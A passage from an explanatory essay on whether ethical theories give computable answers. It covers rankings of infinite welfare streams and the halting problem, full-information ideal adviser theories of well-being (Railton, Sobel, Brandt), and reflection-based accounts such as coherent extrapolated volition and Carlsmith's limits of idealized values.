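Pareto and anonymity do not determine a single ranking, so a program has no one target to approximate, as it does with Chaitin's constant, which is uncomputable but has a definite value. If Svensson's partial ranking leaves two futures unranked, some complete ranking that meets both demands puts the first higher, and another puts the second higher. This applies to nearly every pair, since, as Zame points out, the probability that the partial ranking ranks two futures is zero if welfare levels are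 random.

Until someone specifies which complete ranking is correct, the error in a program's answers is undefined, and even unlimited computing power would not change that.

A utilitarian could reply that one of these rankings is the true one, although nobody can state it. Bales's distinction does allow for a criterion that nobody can use. But people can at least state the criterion "maximize total welfare", so they can judge whether a rule of thumb serves it well. They could not judge this for a criterion that nobody can state.

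The problem depends on ranking all endless lists, most of which no finite text describes. Suppose a theory has to rank only the futures that some program can generate. We could put those programs in alphabetical order and go through their pairs one at a time. Whenever Svensson's partial ranking and our earlier decisions left a pair open, we would rank the future with the alphabetically earlier program higher. This defines a complete ranking that meets both demands, without the axiom of choice. The ranking is morally absurd, since the fate of generations would depend on how programs are spelled. It is still a definite target, and the remaining obstacle is that no program can compute it.

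### Pareto and the halting problem

Let p be any program, and consider the future in which generation n has welfare 1 if p stops at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise. We can find generation n's welfare by running p for n steps. If p stops, the future contains a single 1, so by Pareto it is better than all zeros. If p never stops, it is identical to all zeros. A program that could compare any two futures of this kind would therefore solve the halting problem.

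This argument uses only Pareto, so it also applies to discounted welfare, where mistaking one future for the other loses little welfare if p stops late. But under Anonymity, if p stops, its future is exactly as good as 1,0,0,0,…, and so better than 1/2,0,0,0,…. If p never stops, its future is worse than 1/2,0,0,0,…. A program that always chooses between them must therefore choose wrongly for some p, and the mistake loses half a unit of welfare however late p stops.

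A related result concerns voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters, any rule that combines their rankings and meets a few modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. Peter Fishburn showed that a rule for infinitely many voters can avoid this. But *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) describes a computable infinite society in which any such rule without a dictator would make it possible to solve the halting problem.

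### Giving up anonymity

Discounting satisfies Pareto and completeness, and its error bound lets a program compute each future's value to any precision. But it ranks 1,0,0,0,… above 0,1,0,0,…. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that this workaround for infinite cases also changes how we rank finite ones, where simple addition already worked.

Another option is to replace anonymity with a different principle of fairness, such as Strong Equity, which Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) use in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*. Strong Equity counts a change as an improvement if a worse-off generation gains and a better-off one loses but remains the better off of the two, whatever the size of the gain and loss. Dubey and Laguzzi can write down a complete ranking that satisfies both Strong Equity and Pareto if every set of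 possible welfare levels has a lowest member, as with the whole numbers from 0 up.

Their ranking first compares which generations are at the lowest level. If two futures differ on this, the better one is the one that keeps the earliest differing generation above that level. With levels 0 and 1, the ranking therefore places 1,0,0,0,… above 0,1,1,1,…. A benefit to the first generation outweighs the same benefit to all later generations combined, which favors earlier generations much more than a moderate discount rate does.

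### Overtaking and catching up

The best-known attempts to keep both Pareto and anonymity give up completeness and compare futures by their running totals. One future **overtakes** another if, after some date, its running total is always higher. It **catches up** with another if, after some date, its running total is never lower. By the catching-up criterion, the first future is better than the second if it catches up with the second but the second does not catch up with it.

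Take 1,0,1,0,… and 0,1,0,1,…. The running totals of the first are 1,1,2,2,3,3,… and those of the second are 0,1,1,2,2,3,…. The first leads by 1 after every odd generation, and they are level after every even one. Two other criteria that Zame discusses use long-run averages and discounting with γ close to 1. The verdicts are:

| Criterion | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | The lead keeps returning to 0 | Not ranked |
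| Catching up | The first is never behind | First is better |
| Long-run average | The average lead approaches 0 | Not ranked |
| Discounting, for every γ close to 1 | The first leads by 1/(1 + γ) | First is better |

Swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns the first future into the second, so it may seem unfair to prefer the first. Anonymity doesn't rule out this preference, because it covers only finitely many swaps. Lauwers describes a stronger version that permits reordering within blocks of a fixed length, which makes the two futures equally good. But permitting every infinite reordering would contradict Pareto. Raising the first generation in 0,1,0,1,… from 0 to 1 gives 1,1,0,1,0,1,…, which is better by Pareto. Both of these futures contain infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones, so some infinite reordering turns one into the other, and they would also have to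 be equally good.

The catching-up criterion also leaves many pairs unranked. Let A be 1,0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1,… and let B be 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0,0,…. A's running total minus B's is 1, 0, −1, 0 and then repeats, so neither future stays level or ahead from some point on. If coin tosses determine two futures, the lead almost certainly switches between them infinitely often, and neither criterion ranks them.

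Zame claimed that, for any ranking that satisfies anonymity, almost all random pairs of futures have neither future ranked strictly above the other. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, disproved this by modifying Svensson's construction to give a complete ranking in which ties have probability zero. Their ranking is also non-constructible. Zame's claim remains true for measurable rankings, including all four in the table, and his other theorems are unaffected. This failure to rank futures strictly matters less for policy than for coin tosses, because overtaking ranks one policy above another if the first makes every generation after some date better off by at least a fixed amount.

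Overtaking is explicit but harder to compute than the halting problem. Suppose one future leads another by 1, except that the lead falls to 0 for one generation whenever a certain program prints a symbol. The first future overtakes the second exactly when the program prints only finitely many symbols, and no program can decide this for all programs, even in the limit. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) also prove, in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, that no assignment of real numbers to futures preserves all of overtaking's verdicts.

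Ord uses the hyperreals, a larger number system that includes infinite numbers. He gives 1,1,1,… the value ω, 2,2,2,… the value 2ω and 0,1,1,1,… the value ω − 1. For some futures, the value depends on which sets of dates count as large. A free ultrafilter is a consistent way of choosing the large sets, in which either a set or its complement is always large and no finite set is. The future 1,0,1,0,… is worth one more than 0,1,0,1,… if the odd dates are large, and the same if the even dates are large.

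Choosing an ultrafilter makes the ranking complete, but no finite text can specify one. Ord therefore accepts a verdict only if it holds for every ultrafilter. This gives the same ranking of futures as overtaking, but the hyperreals also let him say how much better one future is than another.

### Weakening Pareto

A third approach keeps anonymity and completeness but counts fewer changes as improvements. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) requires one future to rank above another if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a numerical measure meeting these requirements exists exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, which run endlessly both down and up. A measure therefore exists for the levels 1, 2, 3, … but not for the real numbers from 0 to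 1. When the levels contain such a subset, every complete ranking that meets the requirements is non-constructible.

When the levels are 1, 2, 3, …, the method first counts the generations at level 1 in each future, and the future with fewer is better. If the counts are equal and finite, it compares level 2, then level 3, and so on. If both futures have infinitely many generations at the same level and equal counts at every lower level, they tie.

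This explicit ranking has some unattractive consequences. It places 2,2,2,2,… above 1,10,10,10,…, because one generation at the lowest level outweighs any gain to all the others. It also treats 1,10,1,10,… as no better than 1,1,1,1,…, since both have infinitely many generations at level 1. The ranking is still uncomputable, because if welfare is 1 until a program stops and 2 forever after, the future is better than 1,1,1,… if and only if the program stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

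The demand cannot be strengthened much further. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) considers improvements that reach a share of generations approaching 100%, even if infinitely many generations gain nothing. A complete ranking that counts these as improvements can be explicit only if the number of welfare levels is finite.

### Living with an incomplete ranking

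Someone who accepts an incomplete ranking can follow the rule "never choose a future if a better one is available". When two futures are unranked, the rule permits either. The rule is a definite theory, but an agent that follows it over several choices can end up with a worse future than one it could have had.

Suppose an agent who uses the catching-up criterion is heading for future A, from the earlier example, and can switch to B. The two are unranked, so she may switch. She can then switch to a third future, identical to A except that the first generation's welfare is 1/2 instead of 1. The third future's lead over B still swings between positive and negative, so she may switch again. The criterion permits both switches, but she ends up with a future that is worse than A for one generation and better for none. She could avoid this by refusing to switch to any future that is worse than one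 she has given up. But what she ought to do would then depend on which offers she had already received, not only on how good the available futures are.

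## The adviser who knows everything relevant

A list of welfare levels, like the endless ones in the previous section, makes sense only if each life has a definite value for the person living it. Many philosophers explain that value by what the person wants. But people often want things by mistake. For example, someone may want to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. Full-information theories therefore define a person's good by what she would want if she knew enough and reasoned well, and some philosophers define moral rightness in a similar way. Such a definition is an **idealization**, because it refers to what someone would want or judge under conditions that no one meets.

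Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people acquainted with both options, and counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and R. M. Hare among its later defenders. These theories use the ideal response itself as the criterion, so Bales's distinction protects them only if that response is definite.

### What each theory idealizes

Roderick Firth's 1952 article describes an ideal observer who settles moral questions for everyone. An act is right if this observer would approve of it. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, the observer knows every nonmoral fact, is omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. An omnipercipient observer can picture all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if seeing them. Firth left moral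 facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would make the definition circular.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) tests a person's own desires through what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. The information is limited to logic and what the science and public evidence of the day can support, which is much less than omniscience.

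Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and knowledge of all the facts and laws that bear on his body, mind, circumstances and history. A becomes A+, who also never errs in choosing means to his ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear liquids.

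Railton separates the adviser from the person receiving the advice because their needs differ. It may be good for someone to look up a film's start time, but her fully informed self already knows it and doesn't want to look it up. Philosophers call overlooking such differences the conditional fallacy, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) discusses whether a separate adviser is enough to avoid it.

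Michael Smith (not Holly Smith, who devised the ranked decision guides) applied a similar idea to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, a person has a reason to do something if her fully rational self would want her, as she actually is, to do it. The fully rational self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly, which includes revising her desires until they form a coherent whole. Smith also held that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. *Swimming Upstream* argues that his analysis of reasons fails. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith now thinks the earlier book was wrong about what makes wanting something for its own sake open to rational criticism.

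Together, these theories place four requirements on the ideal person, which the phrase "full information" conflates. This person must know all the empirical facts, know everything that follows from them, be vividly acquainted with every possible life, and reason soundly from all this.

### All the empirical facts

No machine is guaranteed to have a complete model of a world that contains it. Suppose a world consists of 100 switches, 40 of which are the machine's memory. The world has 2^100 possible states and the memory only 2^40, so each state of the memory corresponds on average to about 10^18 states of the world, which the machine cannot tell apart. A short description may cover all the switches if they happen to follow a simple pattern, but they need not follow one.

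Predictions raise a separate difficulty. A stubborn person could ask the machine what she will do next and then do the opposite, which would make any prediction it announced false.

Neither problem affects Railton's definition, because Lonnie-Plus is not a machine in Lonnie's world and Lonnie never hears from him. The facts about Lonnie's body do not depend on whether anything could store them. The difficulty with predictions arises only if the person hears the advice, because the facts then depend on it. Even then, an adviser can recommend whatever would have the best effect, such as telling a stubborn traveller who needs water to drink milk.

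### All the logical consequences

Logical omniscience means knowing everything that follows from what one knows. If the starting point is a fixed list of axioms, a program can print every consequence eventually by generating all possible proofs. But no program can print all the truths about whole numbers without also printing falsehoods. If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For any program p, either "p stops" or "p never stops" is true, and we can translate both into statements about whole numbers, so we would only have to wait for one of them to be printed.

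Arithmetical truth is not computable in the limit either, because it covers questions such as whether a program stops on every possible input.

An adviser rarely needs to know so much. Suppose a mathematician is deciding whether to spend forty years looking for a proof. She only needs to know whether there is a proof she could find, say one of at most 1,000 pages. With 2,000 characters to a page and 100 possible symbols, there are about 10^4,000,000 texts of that length. A program could in principle check them all, so limiting the adviser to what matters to her makes the calculation possible, though still infeasible in practice. The calculation remains impossible for someone who cares about an endless future, like the agent who wants the button pressed some day.

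Requiring the adviser to reason soundly brings back the computational difficulty of planning and coherence. If A+ never errs in choosing means to his ends, he must be able to solve planning problems that are PSPACE-complete in general. An infinitely fast computer could do that. But if a person can make her desires coherent in several equally good ways, as often happened in the simulations of reflective equilibrium, more computing power does not determine which of those ways her fully rational self would choose.

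### Living every life

If a person faces 50 yes-or-no decisions, she has about 10^15 possible lives. Experiencing them all, at 80 years each, would take about 90 quadrillion years. Brandt conceded that even a few options are too many to keep in mind at once. According to Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt thought people should picture the outcomes as vividly and equally as they can, and accept that they fall short of ideal rationality.

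A faster mind would overcome these limits, but several critics doubted that even an unlimited mind could be acquainted with every life. David Velleman (1988), Sobel (1994), Connie Rosati (1995) and Don Loeb (1995) questioned whether anyone could have what Sidgwick called a perfect forecast of all the options.

Sobel, who still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being, explains that the forecast matters because a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option as it really is. He compares the ideal adviser's task to a careful test of ice cream, in which tasters cleanse their palates between flavours and try them in different orders. The test works because a palate recovers, but someone who has lived one life cannot always return to the state she was in before it. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss, since someone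 who has already had many kisses cannot find out what another would have been like as her first.

One response is to let the adviser appreciate all the lives at once. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes Rosati's objection to this. Suppose the choice is between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already have a certain character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no independent personality remained to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that such a person is impossible.

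Another response is to let the adviser live the lives one after another, but then the order may affect what he wants. In a simpler case, a man who learns how calves are raised for veal and then tastes it may find it disgusting. If he tastes it first, he may love it and go on loving it after he learns about the calves. He has the same information either way, so there is no single answer to what he would want if fully informed.

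Railton was aware of this problem. He suggested that we might work out what A+ wants through a series of small changes in belief, since we often know how one new fact would affect someone, but he called the assumption that order makes no difference "a big 'if'". Ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders. Checking that swapping two consecutive experiences never matters, whichever ones came before, would show that all the orders lead to the same desires. This takes 11,520 comparisons, but nobody could make them on a single person, because each requires starting again from the same state of mind.

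Sobel (1994) considered using amnesia to remove the effects of the order in which lives are lived. The adviser forgets each life before living the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, sets out Sobel's two objections. The first is that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the adviser may be unable to judge it fairly afterwards. The second is that the process might drive the adviser insane. Bailey (2023) argues in *What must be lost* that some changes in a person's emotional outlook threaten her knowledge of what her earlier experiences were like, which gives a further reason to doubt the adviser's recovered memories.

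The adviser could read accurate reports of the lives instead, but Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only from experience. Velleman had also pointed out, in his critique of Brandt, that the same facts may affect a person's desires differently depending on how they are presented, such as in words or pictures. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help if several are equally vivid and lead to different desires.

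A theorist could settle such conflicts by choosing the option that wins most often across all orders and forms of presentation. A program might estimate the result by sampling. But the theory would then include a voting rule that was not in the original definition.

### A chorus of advisers

Even if each idealized self has a definite opinion, a person may have more than one such self. Her outlook changes over time, so her idealized self at 30 may disagree with her idealized self at 70. Sobel called this the problem of too many voices. Railton allows that several sets of wants may appeal equally to A+, the idealized version of a person A, in which case A has several equally good options. But this covers only ties within one adviser's opinion, not conflicts between advisers.

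The *Personal CEV* post compares ideal advisers with extrapolated volition, a proposal about machine goals that comes up in the next section. It suggests simulating many idealized versions of a person and letting them vote and trade in a parliament, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Voting alone may not produce an answer. Suppose the selves at 30, 50 and 70 rank travel, family and research as follows:

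- At 30: travel, family, research.
- At 50: family, research, travel.
- At 70: research, travel, family.

Two of the three prefer travel to family, two prefer family to research, and two prefer research to travel. Whichever life the parliament chooses, a majority would prefer another. Trading might break the deadlock, but the outcome would depend on the trading rules.

The post concedes that a parliament may be inadequate as a definition of someone's good, but considers it more promising as a way of finding out about it. One commenter replied that there can't be too many voices, and that the only limit is how many a computer can model. This is right if the voices are evidence about the person's good, since more evidence helps. But if the voices are supposed to constitute that good, a bigger computer will only reproduce their disagreement more accurately. A full-information theory could treat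 lives as incomparable whenever informed selves disagree about them, but then it would no longer rank all lives.

### Advice from a stranger

Some objections accept that the adviser has a definite answer but deny that it settles what is good for the person. Rosati argued that someone's good must connect with what she cares about. For example, a woman might upset her friends by listing their faults. Her adviser must feel the friends' distress to understand her options fully, but if she cannot feel it herself, she may not care what such an adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and need not order the dessert that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would choose. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of what motivates her, so the adviser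 can take them into account.

Sobel's fourth objection was that an adviser used to perfect knowledge might see the actual person's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. A commenter on the *Personal CEV* post suggests that the adviser would conclude this because it treats her life as a loss from its own level, and that people typically weigh losses 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as equal gains. The adviser could avoid this bias by comparing only the lives open to the actual person.

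Railton accepts that idealizing someone may disturb the desires we want to find out about, and says we need a "perturbation theory" to correct for this, as with a measuring instrument. But we can correct an instrument only if what it measures is independent of its reading. Sobel describes a similar argument by David Enoch: it makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. Railton can answer that Lonnie's dehydration, not Lonnie-Plus's opinion, makes clear liquids good for him. He compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the physics and therefore gives the correct probability that a uranium sample will decay at a certain rate. This answer works well for dehydration but less well for a choice between two careers, because Railton identifies the relevant facts about a person A as those that his idealized self, A+, would use in forming his view, and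 differently idealized versions of A might use different facts.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related problem about David, who doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that the account risks being circular if we can tell what David's ideal self would advise only by already knowing that music is good for David. If we infer the advice from his present desires, his good depends on his state of mind. If we infer it from desires he would acquire by becoming ideal, those desires may have no authority over him now. The circularity objection is the weakest, because there can be a fact about David's responses even if no observer could work it out. The objection about authority resembles Rosati's, and unlimited computing power would not resolve it.

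### Better informed, further from the ideal

Since nobody can have full information, it is natural to treat partial information as an approximation. But an approximation needs a target, as a commenter on the *Personal CEV* post explains by comparison with programming a computer to play chess. Telling the program to make wise and well-informed moves is useless, but a definition of winning gives it something to approximate. Even if an ideal adviser provides such a target, more information can still move a person away from it.

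Ines has to choose between a job in another city (A) and staying where she is (B). Once she knows the salary, she considers A better than B by 30 if the new employer is sound. If the employer fails, A is worse by 40, unless the contract guarantees her pay, in which case A is still better by 10. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the employer is sound, and only a 10% chance of a guarantee. In fact the employer is about to fail and the contract does guarantee her pay. As she learns the facts, her preference changes twice:

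| What Ines knows | Expected advantage of A | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| The salary | 17 | A |
| Also that the employer will fail | −35 | B |
| Also that her pay is guaranteed | 10 | A |

If no other facts matter, Ines's ideal adviser prefers A. Ines agrees with the adviser when she knows one fact and disagrees when she knows two. She never makes a reasoning error and has no false beliefs, only probabilities that fit her evidence. If she acts after learning the second fact, she loses 10.

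Knowing almost everything is no safer. Suppose each of 1,000 facts shifts A's advantage twice as far as the last and in the opposite direction. As someone learns the facts in order, A's advantage goes 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on, so her preference reverses with every fact. If her adviser knows all 1,000, she disagrees with him when she knows 999 but agrees when she knows 998.

Information still helps in one sense. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice for an agent who maximizes expected value and updates her probabilities correctly. At the start, Ines expects 17 more from A than from B. If she could learn whether the employer was sound before choosing, she would expect 24, since she would avoid A if it was not. Learning about the guarantee as well would raise this to 24.2. The second fact therefore helps on average, although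 it hurts in the 2% of cases where the employer fails and her pay is guaranteed.

Good's theorem assumes that what the agent values stays the same while she learns. Full-information theories are most distinctive where this assumption fails, because experiencing a life may change what she wants for its own sake. A person may want to join a monastery after one visit, hate the idea after a month there, and want it again after a year. We can't say the change after a month brings her closer to her good, even on average, without deciding whose values to judge it by.

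### Leaving out what is irrelevant

Most defenders would say the adviser doesn't need to know everything. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams asked only that the agent have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she be able to imagine the options accurately. Norlin suggests limiting the information to what the person is capable of knowing, which he thinks Rosati might accept. This limit makes the ideal easier to reach, but it can change the advice. If the guarantee is in a document that Ines has no way of seeing, staying becomes good for her by definition, even though she would be better off moving.

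Limiting the information to relevant facts keeps the original answer, if someone can tell which facts are relevant. Brandt counts information as relevant if having it in mind would affect the person's inclinations. Checking one fact at a time to see whether it changes the person's choice is not enough. If Ines learns about the guarantee before she learns about the employer's troubles, the expected advantage of A rises from 17 to 26 and her choice stays the same. A program that therefore discarded the guarantee and told her about the employer would leave her preferring B. Without knowing more about how the facts interact, the program would have to consider about a billion sets to be sure of catching such combinations among 30 facts.

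Partial information gives a reliable approximation if there is a limit to how much the missing facts can change the valuation. Suppose that the facts Ines hasn't learned can change A's advantage by at most r in total, whatever they are and in whatever order she learns them. If the current advantage is larger than r in either direction, the missing facts can't reverse her preference. If it is smaller, the option that now looks better may turn out to be worse by her adviser's standard, but by at most r. If r shrinks to zero at a known rate as she learns more, the adviser's valuation is computable to any precision. A single fact may still move her valuation further from the adviser's, but by no more than r. Every fact brings her closer only if each one moves her valuation towards the adviser's by less than twice the remaining gap.

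Discounting supplied such a limit for distant welfare, but we know of no comparable limit for human desires. Railton's best evidence is that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. This makes it reasonable to trust well-informed people more in general, but it doesn't rule out cases like Ines's, in which the last missing fact reverses the choice. *On the limits of idealized values* similarly concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, the whole approach is poorly suited to provide an authoritative standard of value.

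The program would also need a rule for working out a person's desires from the physical facts about her. June Ku's program for attributing values to brains, described in a later section, is an attempt to supply one. With such a rule, the program could simulate her learning the facts in many different orders. If nearly all the simulations ended in the same preference, that would be good evidence that the order made little difference for her. If they split evenly between A and B, more simulations would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't show which option was good for her.

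## Reflection that has no last step

An adviser who knows everything relevant has nothing left to learn, but a person reflecting on her values may never finish, because every conclusion can prompt a new objection and she can also come to doubt her method of reflection. Some theories still define what is valuable by where this process would end. Whether such a theory gives an answer, and whether a program could find it, depends on how the process behaves in the long run.

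### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known theory of this kind began as a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004) suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that such an AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together.

In his examples, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew more, he would ask for box B. Fred also plans to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow. The person Fred wishes he were would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky excludes it from Fred's extrapolated wants. Yudkowsky includes the condition about growing up together because people shape each other's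 values, so the AI should not work out what each of us would become in isolation.

The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far a wish falls short of being a clear instruction:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. There may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You might not want a banana if you got one, yet complain if you didn't.
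- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. All three weaken the case for acting on a wish, but they weaken "do this" faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was probably no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it was a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If spread and muddle become too great, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

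Yudkowsky applies the word "spread" to wishes that depend on quantum chance, on facts nobody knows, or on calculations that take too long. A faster computer could reduce the spread from slow calculation, and better evidence could reduce the spread from ignorance. Neither would help if nothing yet determines what the person will want.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a reference site about AI, explains why the designers of such a machine have to give it a computable question rather than just tell it to do what is right. The article imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence. They might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have been stuck with that goal. They would have done better to ask what they would want if they knew more facts, considered more arguments and understood themselves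 better.

A companion article, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, turns the proposal into a theory of what "right" means. For each person at each moment, the word refers to the result of extrapolating her mind as it is then. This result is fixed, so a pill that made her want to kill people would not make killing right, just as a pill that made her miscount the grains of sand on a beach would not change their number. Nobody can carry out the whole extrapolation, but an AI could approximate it and so give her information about what is right.

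The comparison with sand works only if the extrapolation has a result, as counting does when it reaches the last grain. A designer may specify a method of reflection exactly enough for a program to carry out each step, but the steps may still never produce a definite result.

### Four kinds of sequence

Suppose a program simulates a person who is reflecting on whether it is wrong to eat meat. After each step it prints her current verdict, P for "permissible" or W for "wrong". There are four possibilities:

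| What happens | Example | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The process stops | P, P, W, stop | W |
| It settles without a signal | P, W, P, W, W, W, … | W |
| It changes forever | P, W, P, W, P, W, … | None |
| Its end depends on the path | P, P, P, P, … or P, W, W, W, … | One for each path |

The process stops if, for example, she works through a finite list of arguments and then declares herself finished. Finding her verdict is then an ordinary computation, although it may take far too long. If only some people's reflection stops, no program can determine in advance, for every person, whether theirs will, because this is the halting problem.

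Reflection can also settle without ever being finished. Suppose someone keeps searching a moral code for contradictions and accepts the code until she finds one. She will accept a consistent code forever and eventually reject an inconsistent one for good. As with the halting problem, her final verdict is computable in the limit, but if the codes can include some arithmetic, no program can compute it for every code. When the code is consistent, a faster computer would search further but never reach a step that shows she has settled. Only an imaginary machine that completes infinitely many steps could determine that.

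In Yudkowsky's banana example, Fred's verdicts never settle. Suppose we simulate granting his latest wish, ask him again, and keep repeating this. He wants a banana exactly when he doesn't have one, so his verdicts alternate. Even a machine that completed infinitely many steps would find no last verdict. The philosopher James Thomson raised a similar puzzle in 1954 about a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely often within two minutes. The description doesn't determine whether the lamp is on at the end.

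Choosing the verdict that is more common in the long run doesn't always produce an answer either. If the person gives one P, then two Ws, four Ps, eight Ws and so on, the share of Ws swings between about a third and two thirds forever.

When where reflection leads depends on the path it takes, each path may still settle or even stop. But the same person would reach different verdicts if she read the same books in a different order. More computing power lets a program follow more paths, but it doesn't show which path counts.

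*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* draws a related distinction between being uncertain about one's idealized values and having values that are under-defined. Someone whose reflection would eventually settle on one set of values is uncertain about them, and simulating her for longer may help her. Her values are under-defined if her reflection would alternate forever or end differently on different paths.

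A mind with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or repeat itself if nothing outside affects it. Its verdict then stays constant or cycles, and a program could in principle determine which. An endpoint can therefore be uncomputable only if the mind can grow without limit. That possibility is relevant here because Yudkowsky's phrase about thinking faster also covers adding neurons and computing power.

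### Deciding how to reflect

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the choice between paths. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself who knows everything and has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. He admits that he can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, but says it is something like happiness. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have found something precious, or he may have gone badly wrong. On the theory Carlsmith is examining, the answer depends on whether the procedure that produced galaxy Joe was legitimate.

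A more ordinary case is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehood or logical mistake. An altruist who learns this about the book might call it brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. We can predict both reactions with a simulation and still not know whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

Carlsmith considers three ways of selecting the procedure. One is to find a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes, such as giving them full information. But information doesn't settle how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with an intuition.

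Another option is to use whichever procedure the person now prefers. But she may be undecided about that too, and telling her to resolve the conflict by ideal reflection is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule. Relying on her current preference would also make her present opinions about how to reflect infallible. If she learned that her preferred method would lead her to give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

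The remaining option is to use the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, which is circular. We could break the circle by requiring only that anyone who went through a procedure would choose it again. Carlsmith objects that this requirement is too easy to meet, since competent brainwashing would leave its victim grateful for it.

Yudkowsky had noticed the circle and suggested repeating the process until it reached a steady state. Suppose a woman can reflect through debate, solitary study or prayer. After debating she would choose debate, after studying alone she would choose solitary study, and after praying she would choose debate. She always reaches a steady state, but it is debate if she starts with debate or prayer, and solitary study if she starts with solitary study. Yudkowsky accepted that different initial definitions might lead to different self-consistent ones, and said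 he didn't mind as long as we ended up somewhere nice to live. That may be a sensible attitude for someone building a machine, but as a definition of "right" it leaves open which of these results the word refers to.

Any fixed limit on reflection raises the further question of why it isn't higher. If value is what ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

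Carlsmith concludes that a person can't spend forever trying to approximate the self she would become. At some point she has to choose which procedures and which imagined selves to trust, and this choice partly creates her values instead of discovering them. Even if every procedure led to the same cruel future self, she could refuse to follow that self. A program might predict her choice, but on his view the prediction would be one more fact for her to respond to. He admits that he has not fully worked out what keeps such choices from being arbitrary. Without that account, idealization loses much of its appeal for someone who hoped it would show when her values are mistaken.

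### How small differences grow

Critics on LessWrong, an internet forum that has debated Yudkowsky's proposal for years, raised the more practical worry that a person's mood when she first hears an argument may affect which arguments she trusts later. Tiny early differences could then lead to very different values.

A model by George Pólya shows how this can happen even if every path settles. Suppose someone starts with one argument for a policy and one against. Each day she recalls one of her arguments at random, and it makes her think of a new one on the same side. The share of her arguments that favour the policy will, with probability 1, approach a limit, but that limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Although she starts with the same evidence either way, the chance that the limit is above one half is 75% if the first argument she recalls is in favour and 25% if it is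 against.

She can still tell when her own view has nearly settled. If she has 100 arguments and 60 are in favour, there is about a 98% chance that the limit is above one half. But a duplicate of her who recalled different arguments could be just as confident of the opposite. Evidence that her view has converged is therefore no evidence that she would have reached the same view by recalling different arguments.

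### Acting on what the paths share

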